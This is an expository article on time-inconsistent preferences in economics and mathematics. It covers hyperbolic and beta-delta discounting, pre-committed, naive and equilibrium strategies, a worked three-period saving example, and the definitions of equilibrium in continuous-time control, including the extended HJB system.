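# Time-inconsistent preferences: pre-committed and equilibrium strategies, and machines as commitment devices

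## What time-inconsistent preferences are, and three ways to act on them

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when the plan it judges best today will later stop seeming best to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists have studied such preferences since the 1950s, mostly in people who save less than they meant to or keep putting off unpleasant work. Such an agent can bind itself to the plan it prefers today, or it can settle for a plan it will still be willing to carry out when the time comes. The two policies generally lead to different choices, and economists, mathematicians and philosophers disagree about which one to adopt. To bind itself, the agent needs something such as a contract, a locked account, another person, or perhaps a machine that stores the earlier plan and executes it.

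Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example in which an agent will choose on Tuesday between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The agent multiplies anything t days away by 1/(1 + t), so a sum today counts in full, a sum tomorrow counts for half and a sum in two days counts for a third. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent hopes it will wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

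The agent's preference changed between Monday and Tuesday only because a day passed. The agent learned nothing in that time, and the sums on offer and the rule for weighing them stayed the same. On Monday it could even have predicted what it would do on Tuesday and disapproved. Economists therefore treat the agent at each date as a separate self with the preferences it has at that date. They number the selves in order, starting with self 0 on Monday and self 1 on Tuesday.

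The numbers in the example are best read as amounts of satisfaction (utility), not cash. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will value money t periods away at 1/(1 + i)^t, because it can trade present money for future money at that rate. Such an agent could choose the 30 on Tuesday and borrow against it that afternoon. Time inconsistency concerns when the agent enjoys something, and it affects choices about money only to the extent that credit is unavailable or expensive.

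### Why exponential discounting never produces a reversal

The standard assumption in economics is exponential discounting, in which the agent multiplies utility t periods away by δ^t, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. On Monday, an exponential discounter prefers 16 on Tuesday to 30 on Wednesday if 16δ is greater than 30δ². On Tuesday, it prefers the 16 if 16 is greater than 30δ. Dividing the first condition by δ gives the second, so the agent has the same preference on both days. With δ = 0.6, it waits for the 30 (9.6 against 10.8 on Monday, 16 against 18 on Tuesday). With δ = 0.5, it takes the 16, as it already wanted to on Monday (8 against 7.5).

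The converse also holds if the weight on a future date depends only on how far away it is. Write D(t) for the weight on something t days away. On Monday the weight on Wednesday relative to Tuesday is D(2)/D(1), and on Tuesday it is D(1)/D(0). For the agent never to change its ranking, these ratios must be equal, and so must the ratios for every later pair of neighbouring days. Only δ^t has the same ratio between all successive values. Strotz (1955) proved this for continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* and called it the harmony case. With any other function of delay, according to *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), there are as many optimal plans as there are dates, and each is optimal only when judged from one date.

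For 1/(1 + t), the successive ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. The agent switches because 16 is about 53 per cent of 30, which falls between 1/2 and 2/3. On both days, it would have preferred to wait if the smaller sum had been 14, and to take the smaller sum if it had been 21. So a time-inconsistent agent does not reverse itself in every choice, but wherever two of the ratios differ, it is possible to find a pair of rewards whose own ratio lies between them.

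Rationality does not require discounting to be exponential. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential form in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary, and Strotz saw no reason why a person's discounting should take that form. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an agent whose selves disagree can still be rational by the economist's definition, since each self may have complete and transitive preferences and maximise its own utility.

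### Hyperbolic and β-δ discounting

The function in the Monday example is the simplest case of hyperbolic discounting, whose usual form is 1/(1 + κt), where a smaller κ means a more far-sighted agent. A more general version is (1 + αt)^(−γ/α), for which the discount rate at delay t is γ/(1 + αt). This rate falls as the delay grows, so a day's wait matters much more if it starts now than if it starts in a year. Psychologists arrived at these functions from experiments on animals and later applied them to people. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite a typical human finding: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 that day to $110 the next.

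Hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, and most economic work uses a substitute. In β-δ discounting the weights on the present and the periods after it are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

with β less than 1. The factor δ does the ordinary discounting. The factor β multiplies everything that is not now, and it produces present bias, the extra weight on the current period. Phelps and Pollak had used these weights in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about those after it. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied them to the successive selves of one consumer.

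The selves now disagree only when a period that is in the future for one is the present for another. When self 0 compares period 1 with period 2, both are in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels, and period 2 counts δ times as much as period 1. When self 1 makes the same comparison, period 1 is the present and β no longer applies to it, so period 2 counts only βδ times as much. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the Monday agent would rate the two sums at 8 and 15, and the Tuesday agent at 16 and 15. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) suggests an equivalent set of weights that many readers will find easier. It drops β from the future periods and multiplies the present by 1/β instead, so an agent with β = 1/2 counts today double.

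### Delay, date, and other ways of changing one's mind

Rasmusen's main point is that time inconsistency depends on whether the agent attaches its discount weights to delays or to calendar dates, rather than on the shape of the discount function. Rasmusen imagines a parent planning in 2008 for an eight-year-old daughter, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year until 2015 and 5 per cent a year after that, because she will grow more patient. This change in rate causes no conflict, because in 2014 the parent will still apply 10 per cent to the year then beginning and 5 per cent to the years after 2015, as the 2008 plan assumed. Conflict arises if the parent always applies 10 per cent to the next seven years, counted from the current year. The parent then discounts the year 2016 at 5 per cent when planning in 2008 but at 10 per cent when planning in 2014.

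The Monday agent could avoid its problem in the same way. If it always measured delays from Monday, then on Tuesday it would still compare 16/2 with 30/3 and would wait, even though its weights would still be hyperbolic.

Lattimore and Hutter turn this observation into a theorem. They let the agent at date k put any weight on each later date t, so the pattern of weights may change as the agent ages. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if each later self's weights are the first self's weights multiplied by some constant. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes no choice, so in effect all selves use the same weights. For example, an agent that cares equally about every date up to a fixed year and not at all about later ones is time-consistent, but an agent that always cares only about the next ten years is not. If the weights must also depend on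 delay alone, only exponential discounting is time-consistent, which is Strotz's result.

Time inconsistency is separate from impatience. Rasmusen compares an exponential discounter with δ = 0.92 to a β-δ discounter with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96. Only the second has time-inconsistent preferences. It is less patient than the first over three years (a weight of 0.71 against 0.78) but much more patient over thirty (0.24 against 0.08). Preferences can also be inconsistent because an agent gives the present too little weight. With β above 1, an agent keeps saving for a treat and postponing it, which Strotz considered a kind of miserliness.

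People also abandon plans for other reasons, two of which look like time inconsistency from the outside. One is new information. Suppose the agent hears on Tuesday morning that whoever owes it the 30 is about to go bankrupt, so it takes the 16. On Monday it would have agreed with that choice, and a careful plan would have been to wait unless the payer was in trouble. A plan can include any number of such conditions, and a time-consistent agent will follow whichever part applies, while a time-inconsistent agent abandons the plan even in the circumstances it was made for.

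The other is a change in values. Somebody who plans at twenty to get rich and enters a monastery at thirty also has preferences that conflict with the old plan, but in this case a new standard has replaced the old one, perhaps unpredictably. With present bias, the standard stays the same. Strotz describes the man who drops yesterday's plan as having the same discount function as before, shifted forward in time. Self 0 is therefore no wiser or more prudent than the later self. If the Monday agent is offered 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday, it takes the 16. It recommends patience only to its successors. The economic literature blurs the distinction somewhat, because it often calls every such case "changing tastes". Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, for instance, say that tastes have changed whenever the later self ranks the remaining options differently from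 the earlier one, whatever the reason.

### A second source: objectives that are not linear in expectations

An agent's preferences can be time-inconsistent even if it does not discount, as He and Zhou (2021) point out in *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematical literature. An agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed function of its final wealth is time-consistent, because today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's possible expectations. The plan that is best on average today is therefore also best in each case that could arise tomorrow. This argument fails if the objective applies a curved function, such as a square, to an expectation.

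Variance is the standard example, since the variance of wealth X is E[X²] − (E[X])². Suppose an investor wants to maximize expected final wealth minus a multiple of its variance (the mean-variance objective), and the market will either rise or fall this year. Today's variance includes the gap between the investor's expected final wealth after a rise and after a fall. By next year, one of the two will have happened, and the remaining variance will no longer include that gap. Self 0 therefore wants later selves to help narrow a gap that they will have no reason to care about. The later self rejects Self 0's instructions for the case it is in, and news about the market is not the cause, because Self 0 had already decided what to do after either outcome.

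### Strotz's three agents

Strotz described three types of agent in this position. The "spendthrift" does not notice the conflict. It makes the best plan, follows it for a while, then makes a new one, and never understands why its behaviour does not match its intentions. An agent that does notice has two options. It can *precommit* by removing its own later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Strotz's paper opens with Ulysses asking to be tied up, and Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, forgoing the interest. The agent can instead accept that its later selves will do as they please, and choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning, and called an agent that does it "thrifty". Later writers speak of naive and sophisticated agents. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees what its later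 selves will want.

He and Zhou give definitions for an agent that acts at dates 0, 1, …, T − 1. At each date the agent is in some state x, which for a saver is the wealth left over. A strategy **u** assigns an action **u**(t, x) to every date t and state x. Let J(t, x; **u**) be the value that self t, in state x, places on following **u** from then until the end. The preferences are time-inconsistent if a strategy can maximise J at date 0 but fail to maximise it at some later date and state that the strategy leads to.

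- The **pre-committed strategy** is the **u** that maximises J(0, x₀; **u**), where x₀ is the starting state. The agent solves this problem once and carries out the answer to the end, whatever later selves want.
- The **naive strategy** solves a new problem at every date. In state x at date t the agent finds the strategy that maximises J(t, x; **u**), takes the first action that this strategy names, and at the next date throws the rest away and starts again.
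- An **equilibrium strategy** is a rule **û** with the following property. For every date t and state x, the action **û**(t, x) maximises the value to self t, given that all selves after t will follow **û**.

The last definition comes from game theory. The selves are the players, each controls one move, and no self can gain by departing from the rule on its own. An equilibrium strategy must cover every state, so it specifies what self 1 would do with any amount of wealth, including amounts that self 0 will never leave it. Self 0 needs to know how self 1 would use each amount in order to decide how much to leave. When the number of dates is finite, the agent can find such a rule by working backwards from the last date. In continuous time the definition must be modified, because changing the action at a single instant has no effect.

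Naivety can do unlimited harm in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. The agent values rewards in the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 one step later, and continues, intending to stop at the next step. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and continues again. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent never stops and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would plan to stop at the third step and would do so.

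Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in this way. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer rewards that grow so temptingly. They also prove that if the weights of successive selves differ only slightly, self 0 loses little by its own reckoning, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function are harmless.

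### A saver with three periods

A saver has wealth 1 to spend over three periods and earns no interest. Consuming c in a period gives utility ln c, so marginal utility is 1/c and each further unit adds less than the one before. The saver has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, which means it has a strong present bias but does no ordinary discounting. Without the bias, it would spend a third of its wealth in each period.

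Self 0 wants to maximise

ln c₀ + ½ ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂, where c₀ + c₁ + c₂ = 1.

Under the best plan, self 0 cannot gain by moving a little consumption from one period to another, so the weighted marginal utilities are equal: 1/c₀ = ½/c₁ = ½/c₂. Self 0 therefore consumes twice as much as it assigns to each later period, which makes the pre-committed plan (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

Self 1 now takes over, with wealth 1/2 and instructions to divide it equally. But self 1 maximises ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂, and its weighted marginal utilities are now equal when c₁ is twice c₂, so it would rather consume 1/3 and leave 1/6. It would give up as much as 5.5 per cent of its wealth for the freedom to divide the rest its own way.

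To find the equilibrium, one solves the problem of self 1 first, and solves it for any wealth w that self 0 might leave. (Self 2 has no decision to make, and consumes whatever is left.) Self 1 will consume 2w/3 and pass on w/3. Self 0 knows this, and knows that w will be 1 − c₀. It cannot choose c₁ and c₂ separately. It can only choose c₀, so as to maximise

ln c₀ + ½ ln[⅔(1 − c₀)] + ½ ln[⅓(1 − c₀)].

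The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this expression equals ln c₀ + ln(1 − c₀) plus a constant, ½ ln(2/9). It is largest at c₀ = 1/2. Self 0 therefore consumes 1/2, self 1 consumes 1/3, and self 2 consumes the remaining 1/6, so the equilibrium path is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-committed strategy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
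| Naive strategy, as self 0 expects it to go | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Naive strategy, as it goes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Self 0 prefers the pre-committed solution to the equilibrium. In period 0, a sophisticated saver would pay up to 2.9 per cent of its initial wealth for a perfect lock that forces self 1 to divide the remaining wealth equally. The lock would also benefit self 2, who consumes a third less without it, but it would make self 1 worse off.

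### Why the naive saver ends up on the same path

The last two rows of the table show the naive saver. It adopts the plan (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), consumes 1/2 and expects to consume 1/4 next. In period 1 it makes a new plan, consumes 1/3 and leaves 1/6. The naive saver consumes the same amount in every period as the sophisticated saver, but only the sophisticated saver predicted those amounts correctly.

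Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that this happens for any discount weights, as long as utility is logarithmic. The algebra above shows why. The fractions 2/3 and 1/3, which describe how self 1 will divide its wealth, ended up in the constant. Replacing them with any other fractions, including the equal halves that the naive saver expects, changes only the constant, so self 0's best choice does not depend on whether it is right about self 1. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) restates the theorem in a form in which each self consumes the fraction 1/(1 + S) of its wealth, where S is the sum of the weights it puts on all later periods. Here S is 1 for self 0 and 1/2 for self 1, which gives fractions of 1/2 and 2/3.

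Knowing that self 1 will overspend gives self 0 a reason to save less and a reason to save more. Savings are worth less to self 0 if self 1 will divide them badly, which is a reason to consume more now. But self 2 will then be short, which is a reason to save more and make up some of the shortfall. The two effects exactly cancel under logarithmic utility, but generally not under other utility functions.

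Groneck and colleagues work out what happens when they do not. They use the utility function c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), in which θ measures how strongly the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time; the logarithm is the case θ = 1. Their theorem says that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a fraction if θ is below 1. Where the preferences are time-inconsistent the difference is strict, except in the last two periods, when the two agents face the same problem. Applied to the saver with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, their formulas give these results:

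| | Naive saver consumes in period 0 | Sophisticated saver consumes in period 0 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1/2 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| θ = 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50% |
| θ = 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

Whether sophisticated or naive agents save more depends only on θ, and the direction stays the same if people overweight the future instead of the present. The discount weights determine whether the selves disagree and how large the difference in saving is. Understanding their present bias therefore does not necessarily make people save more. Groneck and colleagues attribute the opposite intuition to imagining one sophisticated self who corrects for naive successors. A sophisticated self's successors are also sophisticated and have the same bias, and a self that does not much mind uneven consumption may decide that saving for them is pointless. Governments that hope to raise saving by teaching people about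 their inconsistency would first need to know whether θ is above or below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides. In a calibrated lifetime model with θ = 2, the sophisticated agent consumes 0.8 per cent less than the naive one at the start of life and 1.4 per cent more at the end. With θ = 1/2, the differences are far larger.

The theorem still holds when investment returns are risky and when the agent chooses between stocks and bonds, because each self consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth, however much it has. It fails when the agent faces uncertain wages or cannot borrow, because the fraction that self 1 consumes then depends on how much self 0 leaves it. A sophisticated self 0 can use this to influence self 1's choices, while a naive one does not see the opportunity. Groneck and colleagues show that even with logarithmic utility, the naive and the sophisticated saver behave differently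 once income in the third period is uncertain. This corrects an earlier claim by Salanié and Treich that Pollak's result would carry over.

Selden and Wei show that, where Pollak's result holds, the naive and sophisticated savers follow the same path as a third agent, whose preferences are consistent over time. In the present example, that agent gives the three dates weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 and keeps those weights as time passes, so it chooses (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) at the outset and never wants to change it. An observer therefore could not tell the three agents apart even from a complete record of their spending. To identify the sophisticated saver, the observer would have to offer them the lock, for which that saver would pay up to 2.9 per cent of its wealth. The naive saver would pay nothing because it expects to divide the money equally anyway, and the consistent saver would pay nothing because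 its later selves will keep to its plan.

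## Equilibrium strategies: definitions, existence and multiplicity

An equilibrium strategy is the solution of a game between an agent's successive selves. Strotz had this idea in 1955 but never defined the equilibrium formally, and nobody did so for continuous time until 2006. Small changes in the definition affect whether an equilibrium exists and how many there are.

### Generations as players

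Phelps and Pollak, who used the β-δ weights in 1968, studied this game with successive generations of a country as the players. Each generation decides what share of the country's wealth to save. A saving rate is an equilibrium if it is each generation's best choice when that generation expects all later ones to save at the same rate.

When utility is logarithmic and capital earns a constant return, each generation, like the three-period saver, consumes the fraction 1/(1 + S) of its wealth, whatever it expects later ones to do. Here S is the sum of the weights it places on all later generations. With β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, S is 4.5, so the equilibrium saving rate is 4.5/5.5, or 81.8 per cent.

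Yet every generation would prefer that all of them, itself included, save 89.1 per cent. If they all change their rate together, the extra saving compounds, and the best common rate s maximises 5.5 ln(1 − s) + 45 ln s. (The 45 is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the number of periods over which the saving compounds.) No generation will move to 89.1 per cent alone. In an equilibrium, no self gains by departing alone, but all the selves may still prefer another plan. This can happen even when the equilibrium is unique, as in a continuous-time example in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) where another strategy dominates it.

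A game of this kind may also have no equilibrium. Working backwards from the last date finds one for the three-period saver, but in 1973 Peleg and Yaari constructed a simple finite-horizon game that has no equilibrium if each self's action may depend only on its current wealth. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, attribute this to jumps in the later selves' behaviour. Suppose self 1 will spend everything if it inherits less than 10, will save half if it inherits more, and is indifferent at exactly 10. Self 0 wants to leave the smallest amount that makes self 1 save. If self 1 spends when it is indifferent, self 0 has no best choice, because leaving 10.01 is better than leaving 10.1, and 10.001 is better still, but leaving exactly 10 makes self 1 spend everything.

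Self 1 could break the tie the other way, but a rule that depends only on wealth must break it the same way whatever happened before. That may leave some other earlier self without a best choice. Goldman later showed that finite games of this type have equilibria if the selves' choices can also depend on the history.

### Every state, or only the states reached

Peleg and Yaari also proposed a different test for equilibrium, which He and Zhou contrast with the one implicit in Pollak's work. Under Pollak's test, a self's action must be its best one whatever the earlier selves did. Peleg and Yaari required this only when the earlier selves had followed the strategy, so their test does not apply to states that the strategy never reaches.

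He and Jiang (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time*, defend the narrower test by arguing that today's self has no reason to care whether later selves would abandon the plan in situations that the plan never leads to. In discrete time, however, the narrower test allows strategies that rely on empty threats. Suppose self 1 of the three-period saver divides the money as it likes if it inherits exactly 0.9, and otherwise spends it all. Self 0 then consumes 0.1, because any other amount would leave self 2 with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No self wants to depart from this strategy in any state that it reaches. But if self 1 inherited 0.5, it would not choose to spend everything, so Pollak's test excludes the strategy.

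An investor who wants the highest possible median of final wealth provides a case for the narrower test. The median makes preferences time-inconsistent because today's median, unlike today's mean, is not an average of tomorrow's possible medians. He, Jiang and Kou (2020), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, consider strategies in which the amount held in stocks is a linear function of wealth x. They show that such a strategy is an equilibrium exactly when the investor holds

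v\*(x − ξ)

in stocks. Here ξ is any amount below the starting wealth, and v\* is the Kelly fraction, the share in stocks that maximises expected log wealth. The investor in effect puts ξ in a safe asset and applies the Kelly rule to the rest, so wealth always stays above ξ.

At a wealth of exactly ξ, the rule puts nothing in stocks, and final wealth is certain to be ξ. A self with that wealth could raise its median final wealth by briefly buying some stocks. The rule therefore fails the test that covers every state, as does any continuous rule that agrees with it above ξ. But the test rejects these rules because of a level of wealth the investor never has, and changing them at or below ξ affects neither the path of wealth nor the choices above ξ.

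### Control over a short interval

Savers and investors can act at any moment, so mathematicians often treat time as continuous. The discrete-time definition of equilibrium is then useless, because every strategy satisfies it. Each self controls a single instant, which is too short to affect anything. For example, a saver who doubles consumption for one instant uses up no wealth. No self can therefore gain by departing from any strategy.

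Ekeland and Lazrak solved this problem by letting the self at date t control the short interval from t to t + ε. They took the idea from Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders, where one trader cannot move prices but a small group can, roughly in proportion to its size. In 2010 Björk and Murgoci extended the definition to problems in which chance affects the state. Let **û** be the strategy under test, and let **u**ε be the strategy that uses some alternative **a** from t to t + ε and **û** at all other times. Then **û** is an equilibrium if, for every date t, state x and alternative **a**,

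limsup (as ε → 0) of [J(t, x; **u**ε) − J(t, x; **û**)] / ε ≤ 0.

The numerator is what self t gains by departing from the strategy. This gain goes to zero as the interval shrinks, so the definition divides it by ε to get the gain per unit of time under the self's control. The limit of this ratio must not be positive.

For example, suppose a saver has logarithmic utility, an infinite horizon and wealth k that earns a fixed return. The discount function is h(t) = 1/(1 + 0.05t)³, a generalized hyperbola whose discount rate starts at 15 per cent a year and falls with delay. The area under h is 10. If all later selves consume a fixed fraction of wealth, one more unit of wealth passed on to them is worth 10/k to the present self. By raising consumption from ĉ to c for a short time ε, the present self therefore gains ε(ln c − ln ĉ) and loses ε(c − ĉ) × 10/k. The net gain is largest when c = k/10,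 so consuming a tenth of wealth per year is an equilibrium. A self that doubled this rate for a time ε would lose about 0.31ε on balance.

Self 0's pre-committed plan also starts by consuming 10 per cent, but the fraction then falls to 0.1/(1 + 0.05t), reaching 5 per cent after twenty years. The equilibrium saver always consumes 10 per cent, as would an exponential discounter with a discount rate of 10 per cent.

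### The extended Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman system

The usual tool for a time-consistent agent is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. Let V(t, x) be the value of behaving optimally from date t and state x onwards. Under the best action, the current reward and the expected change in V add up to zero, because the reward collected now is no longer part of the value still to come. Under any other action, the sum is negative.

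With time-inconsistent preferences, V(t, x) is the value that self t places on the equilibrium, and V a moment later is the value that the next self places on it. Self t does not share the next self's preferences, so the expected change in V no longer measures what self t cares about. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016), derive an extended system that corrects for the difference. In the form that He and Zhou give, the best action makes the following sum zero, and no action makes it positive:

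current reward + expected change in V − change of evaluator − joint movement − curvature.

The change of evaluator is the part of the change in V that arises because a new self does the evaluating. Suppose a payoff is due in ten years. A moment later, V is slightly higher because the next self is closer to the payoff and discounts it less. Self t gains nothing from this increase, so the equation subtracts it. With exponential discounting, the correction is V multiplied by the discount rate, and V is the only unknown. With other discount functions, the correction depends on the entire future path under the equilibrium, which makes the equation much harder to solve.

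The joint movement appears if preferences depend on the current state. Such preferences are a third source of time inconsistency, besides discounting and objectives that are not linear in expectations. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) gives examples such as risk aversion that varies with wealth, and targets that move. A market shock then changes an investor's wealth and the standard by which the investor judges it at once, and the term removes the effect of the two moving together.

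The curvature term corrects for objectives that apply a curved function to an expectation. Under the mean-variance objective, self t cares about the variance due to the next moment's news, but V a moment later excludes it. The curvature term adds it back as a penalty.

| Source of time inconsistency | Example | Terms added |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on delay | Hyperbolic discounting | Change of evaluator |
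| Preferences that depend on the current state | Risk aversion that falls as wealth rises | Change of evaluator, joint movement |
| A curved function of an expectation | Mean-variance objective | Curvature |

Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that the first source is a special case of the second. If the state includes the current time, then weights that depend on delay are preferences that depend on that part of the state.

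Calculating these terms requires two more functions, each with its own equation. One gives the value that a self at any date and state would place on what happens from any later point, and the other gives the expected final state. Both are defined for an agent who follows the equilibrium strategy, which is still unknown. So a mathematician has to guess a strategy, calculate the two functions, find the best action at each date and state, and check whether those actions match the guess.

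A sufficiently smooth solution of the system yields an equilibrium. Lindensjö proved the converse in *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (2016), showing that a sufficiently smooth equilibrium must solve the system. Yong had derived a different-looking "equilibrium HJB equation" by dividing time into ever shorter periods. *Optimal Controls for Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022) compares the two and shows how a smooth solution of an equation of Yong's type gives the solution of the extended system.

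Hu and Zhou (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences*, solve the system for an insurance company that can pay dividends or raise new capital, each at a limited rate. They use a weighted average of two exponential discount functions, which can represent shareholders with different discount rates. In equilibrium, the company pays dividends at the maximum rate when its surplus is above one threshold and raises capital when its surplus is below a second, lower threshold. If raising capital costs too much, the company never raises any, even when it is close to ruin. If the maximum dividend rate is low enough, the company always pays dividends, regardless of the risk of bankruptcy.

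### Weak, regular and strong equilibria

The limit condition rules out gains proportional to the length of a departure, ε, but not gains that shrink faster than ε, a gap Björk, Khapko and Murgoci noticed themselves. Suppose a self that departs from the strategy for a time ε gains ε². The gain divided by ε is ε, which tends to zero, so the strategy satisfies the condition. But ε² is positive for every interval, however short, so the self always has a reason to depart.

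In *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, Huang and Zhou (2018) give an example in which an agent controls how often a system jumps between two states. They construct a strategy that satisfies the limit condition even though a self in one of the states gains by departing from the strategy for any sufficiently short time. They call strategies that satisfy the limit condition weak equilibria. A strategy is a strong equilibrium if, for every alternative, there is some length ε₀ such that switching to the alternative for any time up to ε₀ brings no gain. Huang and Zhou prove that strong equilibria exist when the system has finitely many states and the set of possible actions is compact (closed and bounded).

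He and Jiang find that the stronger definition is too strict for the problems economists most often study. They prove that no sufficiently smooth strong equilibrium exists for a mean-variance investor, for an agent who invests and consumes under non-exponential discounting, or for a consumer who plans to leave a bequest.

The saver who consumes a tenth of its wealth shows why. A self with control over the next ε years would do best to start at 10 per cent and then lower the rate slightly, as in its own pre-committed plan. This makes the selves just after it save a little more than they want to. For short intervals the gain is about ε³/2400, which is always positive, but the gain divided by ε tends to zero as ε shrinks. Even control over a full year is worth only about 0.004 per cent of the saver's wealth.

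He and Jiang therefore propose regular equilibrium, which lies between weak and strong equilibrium. It compares values directly, as strong equilibrium does, but considers only alternatives that differ from the strategy at the moment of departure. This excludes the alternative of starting at 10 per cent and then drifting down. Starting at any other rate causes a loss in proportion to ε, so the saver's strategy is a regular equilibrium. Regular equilibria also exist in the first two of He and Jiang's problems. The weak equilibrium they found for the consumer with a bequest is not regular, so the definition excludes some weak equilibria.

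Whether an equilibrium is strong also depends on what a self may do during its interval. If the mean-variance investor can only choose a fixed amount of stock for the whole interval, the known equilibrium is strong, but if the investor can vary the amount, no smooth strong equilibrium exists. This makes no difference for weak equilibria, because the limit depends only on the action at the first instant. Huang and Zhou also show that the equilibria of a discrete-time problem approach a weak equilibrium, which may not be strong, as the periods become shorter. This convergence is a reason to keep the weak definition, at least where every different first action causes a loss proportional to ε.

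The problem of the single instant also arises when the agent decides only when to stop, for example when to sell an asset. Under the rule "stop at once, whatever happens", a self that carries on for one instant changes nothing, because the next self stops. Stopping at once is therefore always an equilibrium by the loosest definition in use. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2019) call equilibria that meet this definition mild. They prove that, for hyperbolic and similar discount functions and a process that jumps between separate states, a mild equilibrium is also strong if it is at least as good as every other mild equilibrium from every state.

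### Rules and fixed schedules

The strategies described so far are closed-loop, meaning that the action depends on the current state. Some mathematicians instead look for open-loop equilibria, in which the later selves follow a fixed schedule of actions that can respond to outside events but not to what the present self does.

If a saver's later selves are going to consume fixed amounts, the budget leaves the present self exactly one amount to consume. Every division of the wealth is therefore an open-loop equilibrium, so the definition doesn't rule any out. In a closed-loop equilibrium, later selves who inherit less also consume less, so the present self can choose between different amounts.

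For an investor, the open-loop definition does narrow down the choice, but the result depends on how one describes the decision. He and Zhou report that in one mean-variance problem, the open-loop and closed-loop equilibria differ if the investor chooses the dollar amount in stocks, but coincide if the investor chooses the percentage of wealth. A fixed schedule of dollar amounts is a different commitment from a fixed schedule of percentages. The closed-loop equilibrium is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it.

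Open-loop equilibria are easier to analyse because deviating now leaves later actions unchanged. Hu, Huang and Li (2018), in *Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control under Constraint*, find an explicit open-loop equilibrium for a mean-variance investor under constraints such as a ban on short selling, and prove it is unique. They value uniqueness because the players in the game are all the same person. In their view, if one person's decision problem has several solutions, all of them should at least give the same value.

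### Many equilibria

Closed-loop equilibria often violate that standard, especially with an infinite horizon. Suppose the generations in Phelps and Pollak's model can react to the past, and each saves 89.1 per cent if all earlier ones did, but 81.8 per cent otherwise. If a generation departs from this rule, its best choice is to save 81.8 per cent, and all later ones will do the same. It prefers the outcome in which everybody saves 89.1 per cent, so it keeps to the rule. The same threat can support any constant saving rate from 81.8 to about 94.3 per cent. With a finite horizon the threat would fail, because the last generation would save nothing whatever its predecessors had done, and working backwards from there gives only one solution.

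Economists often exclude such threats by requiring that actions depend only on current wealth. Even then, several equilibria may remain. Krusell and Smith found many in a growth model, but those equilibria relied on saving rules with sudden jumps. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* shows that smooth rules can also produce multiple equilibria. In its model, successive governments add up the lifetime utilities of living and future citizens, discounted at a different rate from the citizens' own. A continuum of equilibria exists, leading to different long-run capital stocks within an interval. Each government's best policy depends on what it expects later governments to do, and nothing makes governments settle on one set of expectations.

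The interval shrinks to a single point when the governments' discount rate equals the citizens'. Ekeland and Lazrak had earlier found a similar result for general discount functions, where the interval narrows as discounting approaches exponential. So a slight departure from exponential discounting can create many equilibria, but they all lead to nearly the same long-run capital stock.

One way to choose among the equilibria is to keep those that would survive if the selves could agree to switch. In the model with successive governments, this test selects the policy that leads to the highest long-run capital stock. It also undermines the threat among Phelps and Pollak's generations, because a generation that was supposed to punish a deviation by saving only 81.8 per cent would rather return to 89.1 per cent, and so would all later generations. Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith instead kept only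 equilibria that are limits of finite-horizon ones. Harris and Laibson proved that savers with uncertain income and limits on borrowing have only one smooth equilibrium if their discounting is close enough to exponential.

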